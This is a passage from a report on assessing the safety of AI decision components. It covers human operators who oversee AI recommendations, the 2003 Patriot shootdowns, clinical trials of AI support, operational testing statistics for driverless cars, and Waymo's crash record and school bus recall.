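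There is little direct evidence on which approach is safer. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra, which chose movements directly from images, succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting an object, while a conventional control system succeeded in 30%. This supports the idea that merging perception and decision can improve performance, but the test was small and measured task success, not harm. A rule-based planner beat learned planners in the nuPlan tests, but this doesn't show that keeping perception and decision separate is safer, because the simulator gave the rule-based planner the exact position of every object. A fair comparison would have both kinds of system drive from the same camera images in closed-loop tests and count the harm each caused.

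Separate modules may also become harder to assure as systems take on more tasks. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current methods of approving one module at a time will reach their limits in fully autonomous cars, where reasoning across modules can become circular.

### Designs with inspectable outputs

Some designs keep part of both approaches. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes learned modules that pass information through interfaces people can interpret, or that produce readable descriptions on a side branch. The difference matters to an assessor. If the planner receives only a map of detected objects, it cannot take account of a cyclist missing from the map, so the map is a real belief state. If the map is on a side branch, the planner may respond to a cyclist the map omits or ignore one it includes.

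Written reasoning can have the same weakness. Manalu and colleagues left the OmniDrive model out of their experiments because its planner does not use the text. ORION's planner receives a numerical summary from the language model instead of the words.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) instead examines the planning step, using a model that scores several candidate paths. The researchers broke down each score into concepts that people can understand, then used these explanations to find weaknesses and improve the model. An assessor could use such explanations to check whether a path scored well because the lane was clear or because of some irrelevant feature of the scene.

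Engineers can test any such output by changing it and measuring whether the action changes accordingly, as Manalu and colleagues did with text. If deleting a cyclist from the map has no effect on the planned path, the map is not evidence of why the car acted. A planner that depends entirely on the map would pass this test but would again lose any information the map leaves out. Developers can instead let the planner use the full images and add an independent check on the proposed path, although that check needs its own way of detecting the cyclist.

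## Advising an operator, and testing operator and component together

Some decision components recommend an action and leave the choice to an operator. Operators follow some bad recommendations and reject some good ones, and an assessor has to measure both.

### From the recommendation to the action

Suppose a component for air traffic controllers predicts that two aircraft will come too close in four minutes. It scores ten possible instructions and displays only the best one, which is to turn the northern aircraft 15° left. The controller can't tell from the display whether the second-best option scored almost as well, or whether the scores depend on a guess about how fast one aircraft will climb.

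Designers can also show several options, a confidence figure, a reason or an alarm. A list of three options lets the controller compare them, but reading it takes time, and all three may rest on the same mistaken belief state. A confidence figure of 90% is useful if recommendations with that label are right about nine times in ten, including in unusual traffic. A reason, such as a conflict with an aircraft descending from the east, shows the controller where to look. An alarm draws attention to a danger, but operators learn to ignore one that is usually false, and they may assume there is no danger when it is silent.

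The controller has less time for checking than the full warning time. If the controller needs 20 seconds to give the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it, and the aircraft needs 60 seconds to turn far enough, a four-minute warning leaves 160 seconds for checking. The controller has to divide that time among all the aircraft in the sector. Checking also requires information that the component's error has not affected. If the radar track is faulty, the controller may discover the mistake by asking the pilot, but won't discover it by looking at the same track again.

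Arrangements differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Arrangement | Operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Carries out the recommended action or a different one | Nothing changes |
| Consent | Approves an action before the system takes it | The system waits |
| Supervision with a veto | Can stop an action that the system is about to take | The system acts |
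| Remote assistance | Answers a request from a vehicle | The vehicle waits or uses a cautious fallback |

A distracted operator may delay a necessary action if the system needs consent to act, or let a harmful one go ahead if the system acts unless vetoed. The better arrangement therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm.

An operator who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, as when an air traffic controller turns an aircraft into another's path on the component's advice. Missing a danger because the system also missed it is an error of omission, as when the controller fails to notice a conflict because no alarm sounded. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed such over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling a busy operator to be more careful will not help much unless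 the operator also has less to do.

### Remote assistance to driverless vehicles

When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, for instance because a lorry is blocking its lane, it may send a remote assistant camera images and a question, such as whether it may cross the centre line to pass. The assistant answers or marks a path, and the car carries out the manoeuvre using its own collision checks. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over the network.

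Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. If it takes 10 seconds to connect, study the images and answer, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 metres before it gets an answer. The car therefore has to stay safe without one, usually by stopping. In remote driving, a half-second delay adds 7.5 metres to the stopping distance at the same speed.

The assistant sees only the situations in which the car requests help. A car that wrongly classifies its path as clear, as Uber's did in Tempe, does not send a request. Testers therefore need to measure how often the car fails to request help when it needs it, as well as how good the assistant's answers are. The right answer to some test requests should be "no", because an assistant who usually approves the car's plan may also approve it when a cyclist is hidden behind the lorry.

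Many cars may also need help at once. If 1,000 cars each need help once every 20 hours and each request takes a minute, that makes 50 minutes of work an hour, which two or three assistants could manage. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 200 cars need help at the same time, ten assistants would need 20 minutes to answer them all.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

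The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found problems at every stage between the computer and the crew.

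| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Computation | The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The descending Tornado met them. |
| Display | The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. |
| Time | They had about one minute to decide. |
| Checking | The Tornado did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure on board. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic. |
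| Override | The crew could have held their fire, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. |

The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This was an error of commission by people who had the authority to refuse but little information that could have led them to.

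Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Hawley describes how this led to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The extra human step failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what "ready" would do in that mode.

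Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot defended. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones. Almost a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 actual engagements by US Patriot units were against friendly aircraft.

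Army tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report found that the operators' training did not cover this and concentrated on rote drills. The general who requested the study described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so he had a stake in being proved right. But the British inquiry also criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation.

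The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, which could have saved the Tornado and the F/A-18 but could also have let a missile through. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorisation for every shot, and Hawley says ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

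### How often operator and component are wrong together

Let *e* be the component's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the operator catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that the operator wrongly overrides. The joint error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the component is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator catches 40% of its errors but overrides 2% of its correct advice. In 1,000 decisions, the component makes 50 errors, of which the operator corrects 20 and lets 30 through. The operator also overrides 19 of the 950 correct recommendations. Together they make 49 errors (4.9%), only one fewer than the component would make alone.

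An operator reduces errors only by making more correct overrides than wrong ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves this more generally. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always follows any answer they agree on, the combination beats both only when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

Improving the component can turn a helpful operator into a harmful one. The table keeps *c* at 40% and *f* at 2%.

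| Component's error rate | Joint error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 2.6% |

With the best component, the operator more than doubles the number of errors. Real operators might override a better component less often, but they might also check it less carefully and catch a smaller share of its errors.

The formula counts all errors as equally harmful. If following wrong advice can cause a collision, and rejecting correct advice causes only a short delay, the operator in the 5% example is worth having. Dangerous errors fall from 5% to 3% of decisions, while 1.9% of decisions are delayed. An assessor therefore needs the two rates separately and an estimate of the harm from each kind of error.

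### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

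In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

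Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may have extracted some data incorrectly, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both reviews average over very different tasks and participants, so their results cannot be used to predict how a particular operator will perform with a particular component.

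Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical studies in more detail. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the table, an override means a clinician kept an initial answer that differed from the AI's.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
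| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians improved with AI support in all seven studies, and in the last three they also outperformed the AI. In the colorectal study, wrong advice led clinicians to change 540 correct answers, 36% of the cases where it could have done so. But they also corrected 827 wrong answers because of correct advice, so they improved overall despite considerable automation bias.

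In the other four studies, clinicians seem to have been more prone to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, judging by the counts Campagner and colleagues report. Campagner and colleagues themselves suggest that a strong AI discouraged clinicians from correcting it. In the bleeding study, clinicians kept 63% of their wrong initial answers when the AI was right, while wrong advice changed only 15% of their correct ones. The other three studies show the same pattern. Having to commit to an answer first may have made the clinicians reluctant to change it. All four studies used a simulated AI, whereas the colorectal and X-ray studies used real ones.

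Randomised trials of doctors using language models also give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI support improved diagnosis whether doctors received it before or after forming their own opinion. None of the three showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

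It matters whether the rate at which operators adopt wrong AI answers is calculated over all cases or only those where the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI support improved pathologists' accuracy more often than it reduced it. Pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer that made them less accurate in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so this happened in 10% of the readings where it was wrong.

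In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. The AI's advice moved their estimate across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these it corrected a mistake, and in 38 it caused one. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it appeared to make them larger. The evidence about time pressure is weak because the sample was too small for formal statistical tests.

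### Explanations and displayed confidence

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well people performed with AI. In the 2026 review, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger improvements over people working alone. The explanations may not have caused this difference, because the experiments that included them may also have differed in other ways.

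Higher accuracy with an AI's explained answers than without them does not show that the explanations help people catch the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and people alone are right 70% of the time. Explanations persuasive enough to make people accept every answer would raise their accuracy to 90%, but people would catch none of the AI's mistakes.

Other evidence suggests this danger is real. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although some explanations contained errors. An explanation is more useful if the operator can check it. A controller can look for the aircraft a component gives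 as its reason for a turn, but cannot check a general statement that the turn is the safest option.

Displayed confidence can help operators decide where to spend their time. Suppose the component in the earlier example labels 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as low confidence, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. An operator who checks only those 200 has more time for each and might catch 70% of the errors among them, or 21. If the operator still wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations checked, that would add about three errors among the 170. The joint error rate would fall from 4.9% to about 3.2%. But the 20 errors the component made with high confidence would all go uncorrected, and an assessor would have to find out how dangerous they were.

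### Does using the component weaken the operator's skills?

Operators who must take over when a component fails may become worse at doing so if the component does most of the work and they get less practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

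This is a large fall, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for sex but may have missed other differences, and they did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these adenomas matter more for cancer.

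A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
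|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original level, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the odds were 0.69 times their original level, which is below that range, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a fall that large. But the two studies used different AI systems and measured different things, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

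Learning with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, although the study used existing records and covered only six endoscopists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of lost skill in medicine. The evidence does not settle whether AI does lasting harm to skills, so developers who depend on an operator as a fallback need to regularly test how well that operator performs without AI.

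AI support has improved detection in many trials. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of this gap could exist because doctors who had become used to AI did worse without it. If detection had fallen by six percentage points in every comparison group for this reason, the real benefit of AI would be two points instead of eight. Zhou considers this explanation hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

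### How to build a sound trial

A trial needs to compare three conditions: operators alone, the component alone, and operators with the component. Comparing the third condition with the first shows whether the component helps operators, and comparing it with the second shows whether operators improve on the component's performance. For an air traffic tool or a missile defence system, testers can run the component alone in a simulator without endangering anyone. The operators working alone should include some who have never used the component, because using it may have changed how the others work.

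Trials with realistic error rates take a long time. If operators catch about 40% of errors, testers need roughly 90 wrong recommendations to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points either way. They would have to present about 1,800 recommendations if the component is wrong 5% of the time, or 9,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. At ten decisions an hour, 9,000 recommendations would take 900 hours. Testers would actually need more recommendations than these estimates suggest, because decisions by the same operator tend to resemble each other.

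Testers can get more realistic results by recruiting more operators and giving each a long, normal session with only one or two component errors. If the component were wrong one time in five, operators would soon learn to distrust it and would catch more errors than they would in service. Testers can analyse the first error separately, because operators are likely to be more alert after noticing one. As in tests of a monitor, the errors should be ones the component has actually made. Some should be dangers that the component misses, to measure errors of omission.

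Operators in the test should also have their usual workload and no more time than they would have in service. A controller may catch errors when checking one recommendation in a quiet room but miss them in the third hour of a busy shift. Testers should also test the override by measuring how long it takes and asking operators what the system will do next. Such a test might have revealed that an officer could order Patriot launchers to "ready" without expecting them to fire.

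To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know how often operators accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues set two conditions. When the operator's own judgement is wrong and the advice is right, the operator must accept the advice more often than not. When the operator is right and the advice is wrong, the operator must reject it more often than not. This is a low standard for safety, because an operator who accepted 49% of wrong advice would still meet the second condition.

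The effect of advice on an operator's decisions is hard to measure without affecting the result. Asking for the operator's own answer first shows which advice changed it, but may make the operator more likely to stick to that answer. In an emergency, there would be no time to ask. Testers can instead give the same cases to separate groups with and without the component, but they then cannot tell which individual decisions the advice changed.

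### When a human decision counts as a safety measure

In 2026, EASA advised aviation authorities to ask whether the human role an applicant expects is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An assessor can treat the operator like a runtime monitor and ask what share of the component's actual errors they catch in the time available. If nobody has measured this, a statement that a human makes the decision shows who has authority, but not how much safer the operator makes the system.

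The share of the component's errors that the operator catches depends heavily on whether the operator has independent information. Suppose half of the errors come from faulty sensor data that the operator also relies on, and the operator catches none of these but 80% of the rest. The operator then catches 40% of all errors, as in the earlier example. If a second source of information let the operator catch 80% of all errors, the joint error rate would fall from 4.9% to 2.9%. More training on the same display might lower it much less.

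Defenders of human control can reply that measured catch rates leave out a person's main advantage, the ability to deal with unforeseen events. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that reliably predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns the person has just broken a leg can correct the prediction, even though the formula does not include broken legs. This is a good reason to let an operator intervene. But the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment was also an unusual event, and the Patriot crew lacked the information to recognise it.

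Responsibility is separate from control. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer involved in the F/A-18 shootdown for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the officer had followed his training and because the evidence that the target was false looked clearer afterwards than at the time. Hawley also argues that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An assessor who reaches that conclusion about a system should require the same evidence for its decision component as if no operator were present.

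Developers can also change what they ask the operator to do. In most of the experiments in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The 2026 review found better results where the person and the AI divided the task, though this too is only an association. An air traffic controller, for example, might decide which aircraft should land first while the component calculates the headings and speeds. The controller would then use knowledge the component lacks instead of waiting for it to make a mistake.

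## Evidence from operation, and what an update does to it

Tests before release depend on someone choosing realistic situations. Once the system is in service, an assessor can count what goes wrong in real ones. But serious accidents are rare, so it takes a long time to show that a system seldom causes them, and developers usually change the software well before then.

### What running without a failure proves

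Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a report for RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the US had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, testers would need

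3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take more than 12 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a car with a higher death rate than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of completing those miles without a death. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing the test, and one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

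Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on the study with Zhao, notes that the argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Few driverless cars go 275 million miles without a change in one or the other.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out evidence from proofs, simulations or a well-tested fallback. In Bayesian inference, the assessor can use such evidence to assign a prior probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities with the test results. However, few assessors can justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and when the tests produce no failures, arbitrary choices in the prior can determine the answer.

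Conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues use, needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". It considers every prior that agrees with the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Let

- ε be the target failure rate
- θ be the prior confidence that the system meets the target
- *p* be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out.

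If no failures occur, the least favourable prior allows only two failure rates. It gives probability θ to ε itself, the worst rate that meets the target. It gives the rest to a rate just above *p*, where an inadequate system has the best chance of surviving the test. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

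Suppose *p* is the human death rate and the target is 100 times lower. The formula then gives the following distances for 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence in meeting the target | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares the figure of 69 million miles with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the prior confidence, so an assessor has to ask what justifies that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved sound. They expect the best support to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

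The advantage disappears if people die during testing. In the 2019 study's example with 43 deaths, conservative inference needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. This is because its least favourable prior allows only two possibilities, a car far safer than human drivers or one that is not safe enough, and 43 deaths fit the second much better.

### How often driverless cars crash

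Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the most data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with a human benchmark. The intervals below are approximate and are calculated from its published figures.

| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
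|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone suffered serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

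Many drivers never report a crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the injury benchmark by almost half. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not adjusted this way, which probably makes the human drivers look better than they are.

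On its website, Waymo extends the method of a peer-reviewed study by its researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, that study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving injured pedestrians. The pattern is similar in the newer data, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with a predicted 169.

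Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general. The reduction was still 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, which largely answers the objection that Waymo compares new cars with old ones.

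Other objections to the benchmark are harder to answer. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it cannot show whether a Waymo car is as safe as a competent, careful driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is difficult to calculate. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

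There is much less evidence about other operators. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but it compares only the mix of crash types, because it has no mileage figures. The mix can mislead an assessor because it doesn't show whether crashes are more or less frequent per mile. Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as its human benchmark, yet they make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of the benchmark's. Waymo's record is also no evidence about other companies' cars, which have different software and sensors.

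The data show that Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments on city streets than the average driver there would have had. They also had far fewer crashes with serious injury or death, both overall and in San Francisco alone, where they had about two and the benchmark predicts about 32. The evidence is weaker in places where the cars have driven fewer miles. In the Atlanta area, for example, the reported reduction of 100% means that the cars had no such crashes, while the benchmark predicts about two. An average human driver would have a 15% chance of the same result.

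Waymo's data are not yet enough to determine its death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's figures also combine deaths with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's similar distance of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies and the system stays the same.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

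US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the updated software sometimes wrongly moved a car that had already yielded to a school bus, because it calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.

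| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new software |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds while its stop arm is out. This is the first known case |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause. NHTSA opens its own investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix across the fleet |
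| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring, but a media report of a car passing a bus in Atlanta prompted the federal investigation. NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded passing vehicles, and the school district had documented 19 violations by late November.

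The fix made Waymo's cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin district issued its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Community Impact (2025) reports that the company refused. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

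One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the investigation continues. A software change that kept cars from moving off on their own would not have prevented this violation, although a camera on the bus would record it in the same way as a violation in which the car moved off on its own.

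In November 2026 NHTSA announced that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced their rate. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's later incidents may cover a much longer period and a growing fleet. To compare the rates, an assessor would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

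Other decision faults have been found in service. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it issued two more recalls, days after its cars lost access to California's freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some cars had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The favourable crash statistics don't cover the freeway faults, because their benchmark excludes freeways.

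### Near misses and broken rules as early warnings

Waymo linked 12 citations to the original school bus fault, and none involved a collision. Crash rates would therefore have given no warning. A leading indicator is an event that tends to occur before harm does, such as a near miss, a broken traffic rule or a sudden takeover by a safety driver. Such events are more common than accidents, so their rate takes less time to measure. Their connection with harm is

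rate of harm = rate of the event × share of events that end in harm.

Counting violations measures how often they occur, but not the share that end in a collision. Twelve violations without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 22% of such violations end in one. An update can also change this share. If it halves the number of violations but triples the share that end in a collision, collisions rise by 50% even though the violation count falls.

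Even minor crashes can be a poor guide to serious ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises studies of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found that its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human rate and its rate of injury crashes was 80% below. Predicting the second figure from the first would have underestimated the reduction in injury crashes. The early injury figure was a better guide to the later one, which is an 82% reduction after 271.3 million miles.

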